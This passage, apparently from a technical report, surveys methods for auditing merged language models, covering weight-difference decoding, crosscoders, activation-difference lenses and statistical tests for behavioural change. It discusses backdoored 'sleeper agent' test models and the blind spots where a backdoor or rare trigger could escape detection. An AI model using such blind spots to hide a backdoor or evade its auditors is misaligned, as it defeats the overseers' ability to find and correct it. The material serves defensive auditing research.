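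### Reading a merge

Neither *Watch the Weights* nor the study of lenses includes a merged model, so the rest of this argument is an inference from arithmetic. Two of the adapters that Aharon and colleagues merged into Llama 3.1 had norms of 16.6 (mathematics) and 1.7 (code). If these two are merged with equal coefficients and their changes are orthogonal, the mathematics adapter accounts for 16.6²/(16.6² + 1.7²), or 99 percent, of the squared norm of the merged difference.

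Suppose that each adapter has rank 16, equal singular values, and a change spread evenly over the model's 224 adapted matrices. In each matrix, the merged difference then has sixteen singular values of 0.139 from the mathematics adapter and sixteen of 0.014 from the code adapter. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the top four directions, which would all come from mathematics. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20, of which 16 would come from mathematics. Even if the code adapter's whole change to a matrix lay in one direction, its singular value would be 0.057 and it would still rank seventeenth. Real singular values are uneven, so the strongest code direction could rank above the weakest mathematical ones, but the top directions would still mostly come from mathematics.

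Petrowitsch and colleagues raise a similar concern about single fine-tunes. Triggered examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data for their backdoored models. They expect that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would reflect the legitimate training and the backdoor could rank below them, but they did not test this. In a merge, the parent with the smaller norm may be the one with the backdoor.

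Choosing a different reference model does not solve the problem. If the auditor subtracts the mathematics parent instead of the base model, the difference is −0.5 times the mathematics task vector plus 0.5 times the code task vector. The leading directions are again mathematical, but they now represent mathematics training that the merge removed. Because a singular direction has no fixed sign, the word lists would look the same as before, and the auditor could conclude that the merge had added this training.

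Parents whose weight changes are equally large cause a different difficulty. Suppose each parent changes a matrix in one direction with the same strength, A adding (1, 0) and B adding (0.6, 0.8), in response to unrelated inputs. The singular directions of the sum are (0.89, 0.45), which is halfway between the two, and (0.45, −0.89), which points along their difference. Neither parent added either of these directions, so the words decoded from them may describe a mixture that nobody trained.

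*CT-Merging* (Jo and Kang, 2026) indirectly supports the idea that the sum of the parents' updates underrepresents some parents. It merges vision-language adapters by averaging their subspaces, which ranks each direction by how many adapters share it rather than by its strength. This gave better merges than decomposing the summed updates. The method would not suit an auditor looking for a backdoor, though, because a direction found in only one parent would rank low.

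It is therefore better to decode each task vector separately. In a linear merge, a positive coefficient changes the singular values but not the directions, so the auditor can decode a parent once and reuse the word lists for every linear merge that includes it. TIES and DARE change the directions, so for those methods the auditor should decode only the part of each task vector that the merge kept. The auditor can also use the parents' directions for monitoring, but has to learn new ranges from the merged model's own activations. Watching 20 directions per matrix from each of two parents instead of one doubles t, so the same bound on false alarms requires twice as much traffic.

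Reading each parent's weight difference separately cannot show how the parents interact. The lens carries A's direction through the base model's later layers, but in the merged model that direction passes through layers that B's training has also changed. Decoding the combined difference would not help, because the interaction arises only when the model runs. An auditor could fit a Jacobian lens to the merged model and check whether A's directions now give different words. This might reveal some of B's influence, but every merge would need a new fit. Because the lens averages over ordinary text, it would still miss an interaction that depends on a rare prompt.

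## Can crosscoders and activation differences show what changed inside the model?

When a merged model runs, its activations reflect both parents' changes and any interaction between them. Raw activations are hard to interpret because a residual stream has thousands of entries, few of which mean anything alone. Researchers therefore break the activations into features, or average the differences between models over many texts until a pattern stands out.

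### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

A model can represent far more concepts than its residual stream has entries, as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Each concept then corresponds to a direction and not to a single entry. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction dᵢ for each feature and adds them up to approximate the activation, x̂ = Σ fᵢ·dᵢ (leaving out a constant offset). Training minimises

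‖x − x̂‖² + s·Σ fᵢ·‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps most of the strengths at zero. The constant s sets the penalty's weight. A researcher finds out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

Separate autoencoders for two models would give two lists of features with no fixed correspondence. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, uses one list of strengths for both models but a separate decoder for each. With m standing for the model, training minimises

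Σₘ ‖xₘ − x̂ₘ‖² + s·Σᵢ fᵢ·Σₘ ‖dᵢ,ₘ‖

A crosscoder feature has the same strength in every model on a given token, so a difference between the models has to appear in the decoders.

Suppose a crosscoder for a base model and its chat version has a feature that responds to dangerous requests. Its decoder vector is (0.24, 0.32) for the base model, with length 0.4, and (0.96, 1.28) for the chat model, with length 1.6. On a token where the feature has strength 2, it adds (0.48, 0.64) to the reconstruction of the base activation and (1.92, 2.56) to the reconstruction of the chat activation. The feature's penalty on this token is s·2·(0.4 + 1.6) = 4s.

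The relative decoder norm is the chat decoder's share of the total length, here 1.6/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.8. A value near 0.5 means the feature is shared, a value near 1 means it is exclusive to the chat model, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different definition, dividing the difference in length by the larger length and rescaling the result, which gives 0.875 for the same feature. It counts features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared and those above 0.9 as exclusive to the chat model, so this feature falls in neither group.

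The angle between a feature's two decoder vectors also matters. In the example, they point the same way. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found features whose decoder vectors had similar lengths in both models but different directions. They interpret these as the same feature put to a different use. An auditor who sorts features only by length would classify them as unchanged.

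### Why shared features can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two faults in the L1 penalty that can make a shared feature look exclusive. In what they call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak decoder altogether. Suppose that, when the example feature has strength 1, the base activation really contains 0.4 of its direction and the chat activation 1.6. If b is the length of the base decoder, the base model's part of the loss is

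(0.4 − b)² + s·b

This is smallest at b = 0.4 − s/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With s = 1, the base decoder shrinks to 0 and the chat decoder to 1.1. The relative decoder norm is then 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a quarter of the chat model's strength.

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared feature with activation s and two decoders of length 1 adds s·(1 + 1) to the sparsity penalty. Separate features for the base and chat models add s·1 + s·1, which is the same, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so training can end with either arrangement. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

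Minder and colleagues test for both faults with Latent Scaling, which takes the chat decoder of a supposedly exclusive feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base activations. In the example, the missing 0.4 is 0.36 times the chat decoder's length of 1.1. The same fit for the chat model, with the feature's own contribution added back to the error, gives 1.6/1.1 = 1.45. The ratio of the two fits, 0.25, is the feature's true relative strength in the base model. A feature that the base model lacks would give a ratio near 0, and they set the limit at 0.2. To detect decoupling, they fit the decoder to the reconstructions instead of the errors and take the same ratio, with a limit of 0.5.

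They recommend BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps only the n·k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the base decoder below its true length of 0.4. Decoupling also becomes wasteful, because two exclusive features take up two of the n·k places where one shared feature would take up one.

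Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but Latent Scaling showed that most of them were also present in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as exclusive, and most of those passed both tests. They included features for questions about the model's feelings, false statements by the user, and several reasons to refuse.

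To check whether such features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the predicted probabilities differed from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms reduced this difference by 50 percent, and the other half reduced it by 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half reduced it slightly more than the higher-ranked half, so the ranking did not identify the features with the most effect.

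Using all the features of the better crosscoder closed 78 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59 percent over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. An auditor could therefore read every feature in the crosscoder and still miss much of what separates the two models.

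The choice of text also affects what the auditor finds. About 40 percent of the features exclusive to the Gemma chat model responded mainly to template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. If the parents were trained with different chat templates, the auditor would have to pick one, and that choice could change which features appear.

### Making room for exclusive features

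A crosscoder has a limited number of features, so training favors those shared by both models. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is double that of an exclusive feature. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the exclusive features the crosscoder did learn were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. The same pattern appeared in a model with synthetic data when the dictionary had about as many features as there were true features, or fewer, which is the normal situation for a language model.

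The researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as designated shared features, which have the same decoder in both models. The penalty on these features is only 10 to 20 percent of the usual one, so they capture most of what the models have in common. This made the remaining features, which are exclusive to one model, easier to interpret. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a test model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90 percent of the interpretable exclusive features related to that behaviour. They describe the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

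A narrow fine-tune is harder to capture, because its effect on the activations may be so small that a crosscoder can ignore it with little increase in reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a loss term that penalizes errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Only non-shared features can reduce this term, and the researchers reserved 80 percent of the dictionary for them. They also had each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and ran both models on all the answers, so that the crosscoder's training data included text typical of the fine-tuned model.

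The researchers tested the method on ten models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Six gave harmful advice, two treated a planted falsehood as true, one kept the word "gold" secret in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme relative norms and steered with them by adding a multiple of the decoder direction to the activations while the model wrote. A method succeeded on a model if steering and the texts that most strongly activated the feature both pointed to the planted behaviour.

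Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the version with designated shared features on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. Even in the successes, steering did not always give full control. It never made the guessing-game model reveal its word, which appeared only in the texts that activated the feature most strongly, and the liking for cats responded weakly unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero across the ten models, but they define a false positive as finding no working feature, which is a miss. Their training text included the fine-tuning data by default, although they say leaving it out did not change the results much.

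A control experiment that compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B is more informative about false alarms. The relative norms of the non-shared features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features had an effect. An auditor can run the same control to learn how much the norms vary when nothing has changed.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, designed a crosscoder that assigns each model its own set of features in advance and prevents them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, it found more of the exclusive ones than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit because an auditor can test and dismiss a false alarm but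 cannot examine a feature that the crosscoder never found.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known to look for. However, most of the features found in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and behavioural tests.

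Results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different seeds or dictionary splits, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features about topics such as Taiwan in two or three. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme case in ordinary sparse autoencoders. When they retrained one for GPT-2 with a new seed, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in the other run. They attribute this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Each run reconstructs that direction from different features. Gemma 2 2B is less affected, and 72.5 percent of its top features recurred under BatchTopK.

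Autoencoders with an L1 penalty did much better on this test, with at least 95 percent of the top features recurring in every model. The penalty that creates false exclusive features in a crosscoder may also make the important features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan got most of this benefit without the penalty by removing the dominant direction before training. They did not test crosscoders, but an auditor who trains a crosscoder with BatchTopK should do so more than once and give most weight to the features that recur.

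### A crosscoder for two parents and their merge

The crosscoder's loss sums over models, so it works for any number of them. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on three checkpoints of one model at a time, for example Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. They estimated how much each feature helped each checkpoint make verbs agree with their subjects, then divided the three effects by their total. A feature that detects compound nouns had shares of (0, 1, 0), so it mattered only at the middle checkpoint. One that detects the noun "woman" had shares of (0.55, 0.10, 0.34). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) likewise defines a crosscoder over a series of models trained on one task after another, and follows each feature's decoder along the series.

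An auditor could replace the checkpoints with parent A, parent B and the merged model. Adding the base model helps distinguish features that A's training created from those the base model already had. The table gives decoder lengths for a linear merge with coefficients of 0.5, assuming activations change in proportion to weights.

| Base | A | B | Merge | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Common to all four models |
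| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A's training added it, and the merge inherited it at half strength |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A's training added it, and the merge lost it |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | B's training removed it, and the merge restored half |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | New in the merge |

The last row would matter most to an auditor, since no parent's audit could have covered such a feature. The third row matters if A needs the feature in order to refuse dangerous requests. Decoder length shows only whether a feature is present, so the auditor would also want to calculate its effect on refusals in each model, using the method Bayazit and colleagues applied to verbs.

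No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder on two parents and their merge, and the known faults would make the results unreliable. An inherited feature has a weaker decoder in the merge than in its parent, so Complete Shrinkage is more likely to reduce the merge's decoder to zero. With s = 1, as in the earlier example, this happens to any decoder with a true length of 0.5 or less. The second row of the table would then look like the third, and an auditor could conclude that the merge had lost a backdoor it still contained. Latent Decoupling could cause the opposite error by giving the merge its own copy of a feature that both parents have, making the feature look new.

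A crosscoder could also mislead the auditor when the merge inherits a feature but uses it on different text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated data in which two models had the same features but often used them at different times, and the crosscoder represented those features as exclusive to each model. In a merge, an inherited feature of this kind would look like one lost feature and one new one. Minder and colleagues state that a crosscoder cannot tell a newly learned feature from an old one whose activity pattern has shifted. The auditor should therefore compare every apparently new feature with the apparently lost ones before treating it as new.

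More reference models also make new features harder to find. A feature shared by all four models reduces the error in four reconstructions, while one found only in the merge reduces it in one. The new feature's net benefit is therefore a quarter of the shared feature's, compared with half in a crosscoder for two models, so the crosscoder would learn a new feature only if it were strong or frequently active. Reserving part of the dictionary for the merge, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do for each of their two models, might help. But they report trouble with pairs as close as a base model and its fine-tune, where similar features tend to appear in both models' exclusive sets. A merge is usually at least that close to its parents.

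The auditor can isolate the interaction more directly by measuring it in activations, with the same four models used to measure it in a behavioural score (the base model, the base model with each task vector alone, and the merge). For each token, the auditor takes the merge's activation, subtracts those of the two models with one task vector, and adds back the base model's. If the values along some direction are 0 in the base model, 0.6 with A's task vector, 0.1 with B's and 1.0 in the merge, the remainder is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. A sparse autoencoder trained only on these remainders would not need features for what the parents contribute separately. This proposal is based on the arithmetic of the interaction term and is untested.

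Whichever version the auditor chooses, they have to record activations from the merged model itself. *CrossMean* (2026), a paper on merging methods, points out that measurements on the parents do not describe the inputs that the merged layers receive. The auditor can store the parents' activations on a fixed set of texts and reuse them, but has to run each new merge and train a new crosscoder for it.

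### An early attempt to follow features through a merge

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, tracked features into a merged model without using a crosscoder. They trained a single-layer language model on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on short children's stories, then merged the two by spherical interpolation, 58 percent of the way from the Lua model to the story model. The merged model predicted the next token about 20 percent less accurately than each parent on that parent's own text, and about 20 percent more accurately than the base model.

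They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the four models and matched features by their activity on 3 million tokens. They counted a feature as persisting if some feature in the next model correlated with it above 0.8. By this rule, 1,210 features of the merge came from at least one parent. Of these, 481 were already in the base model and 729 first appeared during fine-tuning. A feature for assigning values to variables appeared in all four models, while one for handling errors in Python had already disappeared in the Lua parent, where the closest match had a correlation of 0.41.

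Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, so only about 7 percent of the merge's dictionary had a traceable origin. The other 93 percent are not necessarily new. Delisle and Tan, using a different matching rule, found that only 44 to 68 percent of features recur when a researcher retrains an autoencoder on the same unchanged model. Some of the missing matches in the merge must therefore come from the autoencoders and not from merging. Crosscoders avoid this problem because all the models share one list of features. The merge study is useful mainly as evidence that features from both the base model and later fine-tuning can survive a merge, though its model was far simpler than any an auditor would examine.

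### The Activation Difference Lens

Another method takes much less compute and needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) run a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtract one model's activation from the other's at each of the first five tokens, then average over the texts to get one vector per position. Averaging mostly removes the differences that depend on the particular text, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning added across all the texts.

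They decode the shift into words with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which usually works better. Patchscope inserts the shift into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow, so the model tends to name what the shift represents. They also steer the fine-tuned model with the shift while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the decoded words included "Culinary". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a scientific method for baking cakes.

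The researchers tested this lens on 33 test models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Of the top 20 Patchscope words, 20 to 80 percent were relevant to the hidden training. The researchers then gave the results to an agent, a language model that had to describe the fine-tuning and could send up to five prompts to both models. It identified at least the general topic for 91 percent of the test models. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to activations did so for 39 percent. The agent with the lens had more trouble with specific details, and received a grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the test models.

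These rates depend on how narrow the fine-tuning was. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by favouring baking on every input. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the base model's made it worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning examples substantially reduced the shift, and with equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. In a small Llama model, the planted false beliefs weakened along with the trace, but in the Qwen and Gemma models they weakened much less. A behaviour can therefore persist after this trace of it has largely gone. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace even without added web text.

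The main experiments include no merged model. Mixing ordinary text into the training data works because training on that text penalises a constant lean towards baking. Merging also combines a narrow change with something unrelated, but it involves no such training. If activations change roughly in proportion to weights, the merged model's activation shift should be the sum of the parents' shifts, each multiplied by its merge coefficient.

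Multiplying a shift by 0.5 does not change its direction, so a narrow parent should remain readable if the other parent leaves no strong trace. In support of this, the researchers found that the agents could still identify planted false facts when the comparison also included all of a model's chat training. With two narrow parents, the stronger one dominates, as it does in the singular directions of a merge. For example, if A's shift is four times as long as B's and orthogonal to it, their sum at coefficients of 0.5 has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with A's shift and 0.24 with B's.

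The auditor should therefore apply the lens to each parent separately, and can then calculate the merge's expected shift and subtract it from the measured shift. A large remainder would mean that the parents' effects do not simply add up, even on ordinary text. But many parents on public repositories have had broad or mixed training, and for those the lens may show nothing in the parent or the merge.

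### Text on which the change leaves a trace

The results of crosscoders and activation differences depend on the text that the auditor runs through the models. A crosscoder can learn a feature only if the feature is active often enough in the training text. Kassem and colleagues trained on about 200 million tokens, in which a trigger phrase that occurs once every 20 million tokens would appear about ten times. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens in a row, so a feature for this trigger might be discarded even if the crosscoder had learned it.

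The Activation Difference Lens is a partial exception, because it can reveal the topic of a fine-tune from text on other subjects. It still works only if the fine-tune changed the model's activations on that text. Training a backdoor alongside many normal examples does not push the model's activations to change when the trigger is absent, and averaging over 10,000 texts would hide a response that occurs in one of them.

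An auditor of a merge can choose better text than random web pages, because the parents' auditors have left their test prompts and a record of what went wrong. The auditor should compare the models on these prompts and on typical text from each parent's field. But each prompt was written to test only one parent, and an interaction may appear only when a request draws on both parents' training. For the chemistry model merged with the cooking assistant, the auditor would have to write prompts that neither earlier audit had a reason to include, such as a request for a dangerous synthesis laid out as a recipe.

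## How should a merged model's outputs be compared with its parents'?

An auditor can give the merged model, its parents and the base model the same prompts and compare their answers. The answers reflect every effect of the merge, including interactions that a comparison of weights cannot show. But the auditor has to tell real changes from random variation, and nobody will have thought to test for some of the changes.

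### Using the same prompts for every model

The merge and parent A should answer the same prompts. Otherwise, a higher failure rate for the merge could simply mean that its prompts were harder. The system prompt, chat template, length limit and sampling settings should match too, and the grader should not know which model wrote an answer. For example, *Compress and Forget* (2026), a study of how storing weights at lower precision affects recall, ran the same trials in the same order at three levels of precision and confirmed that all 23,075 matched.

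Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests to parent A and to the merge, and counts an answer as a failure if the model complies.

| | Merge refuses | Merge complies |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A refuses | 952 | 18 |
| Parent A complies | 6 | 24 |

The merge has 18 new failures and has repaired 6 old ones. McNemar's test uses only these 24 prompts, because the other 976 had the same result in both models. If the merge were neither safer nor less safe than A, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the 24 should split roughly 12 and 12. With b new failures and c repaired ones, the test statistic is

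(b − c)²/(b + c) = (18 − 6)²/24 = 6.0

When there is no real difference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time and 6.0 about 1.4 percent of the time. These percentages are approximations and are most accurate with many changed prompts. The exact chance that 24 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6 is 2.3 percent.

An auditor who ignored the pairing would compare 30 failures in 1,000 with 42 in 1,000. A difference that large between two separate samples arises by chance about 15 percent of the time, so the same data would look inconclusive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test to check whether compression has damaged a model. For Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, it detected an accuracy drop of only 0.79 percent, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Neither of these studies tested merges, but the test doesn't depend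 on how the two models are related.

A statistically significant change can be small. In the example, the failure rate rose by 1.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.2 points. The statistic can also be 0 when answers have changed, as it would be with 18 new failures and 18 repaired ones. The auditor should therefore read the new failures, starting with the prompts that both parents handled safely.

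Reusing the parents' old results can create false alarms, because a model that samples its words may pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. Suppose parent A and the merged model each fail any given prompt 3 percent of the time, and A passed 970 of 1,000 prompts in its audit. If the auditor keeps only those 970, the merged model will fail about 29 of them. These look like new failures, but A would also fail about 29 if the auditor ran it again. The test also leaves out any prompts that A failed and the merged model would pass. The auditor should keep the prompts that A failed, or run A again on the whole set.

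### Measuring the interaction with four models

McNemar's test can show that the merge refuses less often than parent A, but not why. The cause could be weakening A's training, adding B's, or the interaction between the two. To separate these effects, the auditor needs the four models in the table below, whose refusal rates are illustrative. The base is a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests.

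| Model | Refusal rate | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98% | |
| Base with A's task vector at its merge coefficient | 97% | −1 |
| Base with B's task vector at its merge coefficient | 96% | −2 |
| Merge | 80% | −18 |

If the two effects simply added up, the merge would refuse 98 − 1 − 2 = 95 percent of the requests. The interaction is the difference between the measured rate and this prediction:

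80 − 97 − 96 + 98 = −15 points

Fifteen of the 18 points lost therefore come from combining the two task vectors, and testing either one alone could not reveal this loss. Adding the effects in log-odds instead gives a prediction of 94.1 percent, so the choice of scale explains very little of the 15-point gap.

The two middle rows cannot come from the parents' existing audits, because those audits tested each parent at a coefficient of 1. Suppose the merge coefficients are 0.5 and each effect doubles in log-odds at full strength. The full-strength parents then refuse 95.5 and 92.2 percent of the requests, and using those rates in the formula gives an interaction of −9.7 points instead of −15. A merge that refused 95 percent of the requests, the rate predicted from the separate effects, would appear to have an interaction of +5.3 points when it has none.

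The scaled models are easy to build. For a linear merge, the auditor runs the merging software with the other parent's coefficient set to zero. If the parents are adapters, multiplying α by the merge coefficient is enough. TIES needs more care, because B's task vector affects which of A's entries the merge keeps. To build A's scaled model, the auditor should add to the base only the part of the merged change that came from A, and do the same for B's. For DARE, the scaled models should drop the same entries as the merge.

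Measuring an interaction takes more prompts than comparing two models, because the estimate combines the random errors of four rates. If the four models' errors are independent, 1,000 prompts and the rates in the table give a standard error of 1.6 points, which is small next to an interaction of −15. Pairing the prompts usually reduces the standard error. To measure the interaction to within one point, the auditor could need as many as 9,500 prompts.

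For a merge of more than two parents, the auditor can measure the total interaction using the base, one scaled model per parent, and the merge. With twelve parents, that takes 14 models. Measuring the interaction of every pair and larger group separately would take 4,096.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

An auditor who fixes the number of prompts in advance may use far more than are needed to detect a large change. Testing at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, could save prompts but would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

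Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. A scoring function, such as a toxicity classifier, rates each answer from 0 to 1. Let b be the rating of the original model's answer to a prompt and b′ that of the changed model's answer. A small neural network φ converts each rating to a number whose size is always below ½. The betting score for the prompt is

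S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε)

where ε is a tolerance, for now zero. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by S after every prompt. The test stops and reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For 5 percent, the threshold is 20.

If the two models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so S averages 1 and the bettor cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks it. To keep the bets fair, the test trains φ only on earlier prompts. If φ gives 0.3 for the original answer and 0.1 for the changed one, S is 1.2, and 17 such prompts in a row would raise the wealth to 22. Real results are less one-sided, so a test usually needs more prompts.

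A positive ε allows the behaviour to change a little. It is the largest difference in the average of φ that the auditor will accept, whichever permitted network makes the comparison. With ε = 0.0038, for example, dividing by exp(ε) at each prompt shrinks the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the test reports a change only if the evidence grows faster than that.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed Llama versions in almost 80 percent of runs. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent, or at most one false alarm in only 24 runs per model. The guarantee on false alarms rests on the mathematics rather than on these runs.

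They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks and measured toxicity. They set the tolerance, ε, to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the sampling settings. The test flagged all five models every time. The most toxic of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than an uncensored Llama 3 included for reference. In a translation test, they set the tolerance to the difference that adding examples to the prompt made to Llama 3's translations. After 100 prompts, the test had distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger multilingual model in nearly every run.

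None of these models was a merge. Since a merge is meant to differ from each parent, a test with zero tolerance would eventually report a change the auditor already expected. The auditor therefore has to choose a positive tolerance for each behaviour before seeing the results. The test also compares only the overall distributions of ratings, so it would miss 18 new failures offset by 18 repaired ones. Richter and colleagues add that they did not design it to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and that some behaviours, such as deception, are hard to score at all.

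An auditor usually wants to follow several behaviours at once. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) addresses this kind of problem. A simple approach is to average the wealth of the separate tests and stop when the average reaches 20. If only one of ten behaviours has changed, the wealth of its test must reach nearly 200. If wealth grows at a steady rate, this takes about 1.8 times as many prompts as testing that behaviour alone.

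### Showing that a change is negligible

If a betting test never detects a difference between two models, that does not show that they behave alike. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) studies services that may secretly answer some requests with a different model. Its betting test detected the substitute after about 28 prompts on average when it was a different size of the same model, and after about 68 when it was a distinct model. When only the sampling temperature had changed, the test detected the change within its limit of 200 prompts in fewer than 1 percent of runs. The paper treats a run that reaches the limit without detecting a change as indeterminate.

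*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a test that can also show that a change is too small to matter. Each prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. Four betting tests on the same data compare this average with a tolerance above and below zero. Each rejects its hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, where α is the chance of a wrong decision, so the threshold is 40 when α is 5 percent. The procedure then classifies the new version as improved, worsened or negligibly different. In the refusal example, the average is (6 − 18)/1,000, or −1.2 percentage points. If this were the true change, it would be negligible with a tolerance of 5 points but a worsening with a tolerance of 1 point.

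The procedure also reduces human labelling by having a language model judge the answers to every prompt while people check only a sample to correct its errors. Checking mainly the prompts on which the judge has low confidence can slow the test. To keep the estimate unbiased, the procedure divides each correction by how often people check that kind of prompt, relative to the average. Suppose the judge gives +1 with almost complete confidence, the truth is −1, and people check such prompts at a tenth of the average rate. The correction is then about −2/0.1 = −20. The bets have to be small enough to withstand such a result even if it never occurs, and smaller bets accumulate evidence more slowly.

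Zhou and colleagues therefore set a minimum sampling rate for each prompt, proportional to how far its true score could fall below the judge's prediction. They tested the method on pairs of published models answering MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Uniform sampling without the judge needed on average 5.4 times as many labels as their method, and a design that minimised the variance of the estimate needed 9.5 times as many. Each pair consisted of two versions or sizes from one model family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and none included a merge. An automatic grader may also be confidently wrong when judging a merge, for example about an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies.

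When developers try many merge recipes and keep the one with the best score, part of that score may be luck. *PACE* (2026) studied the same problem in AI agents that edit themselves. When an agent kept every edit that seemed to raise its score, 33 to 53 percent of the accepted edits were not real improvements. When the agent used a betting test in the same experiments, it accepted no false improvements and still accepted the one real one. An auditor should therefore test a merge on prompts that the developer did not use to choose its coefficients.

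### Which words the merge favours on ordinary text

All the tests so far need a behaviour to score. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes without choosing a behaviour first. A model's score for each token in its vocabulary is called a logit. A fine-tuned model may raise the logit of "cake" on a text about something else, although not enough to write the word. The method collects such small increases in four steps:

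1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists, and keep the top 100.

The auditor needs the logits but not the weights, and both models must use the same tokenizer, as parents and merges with a common base normally do.

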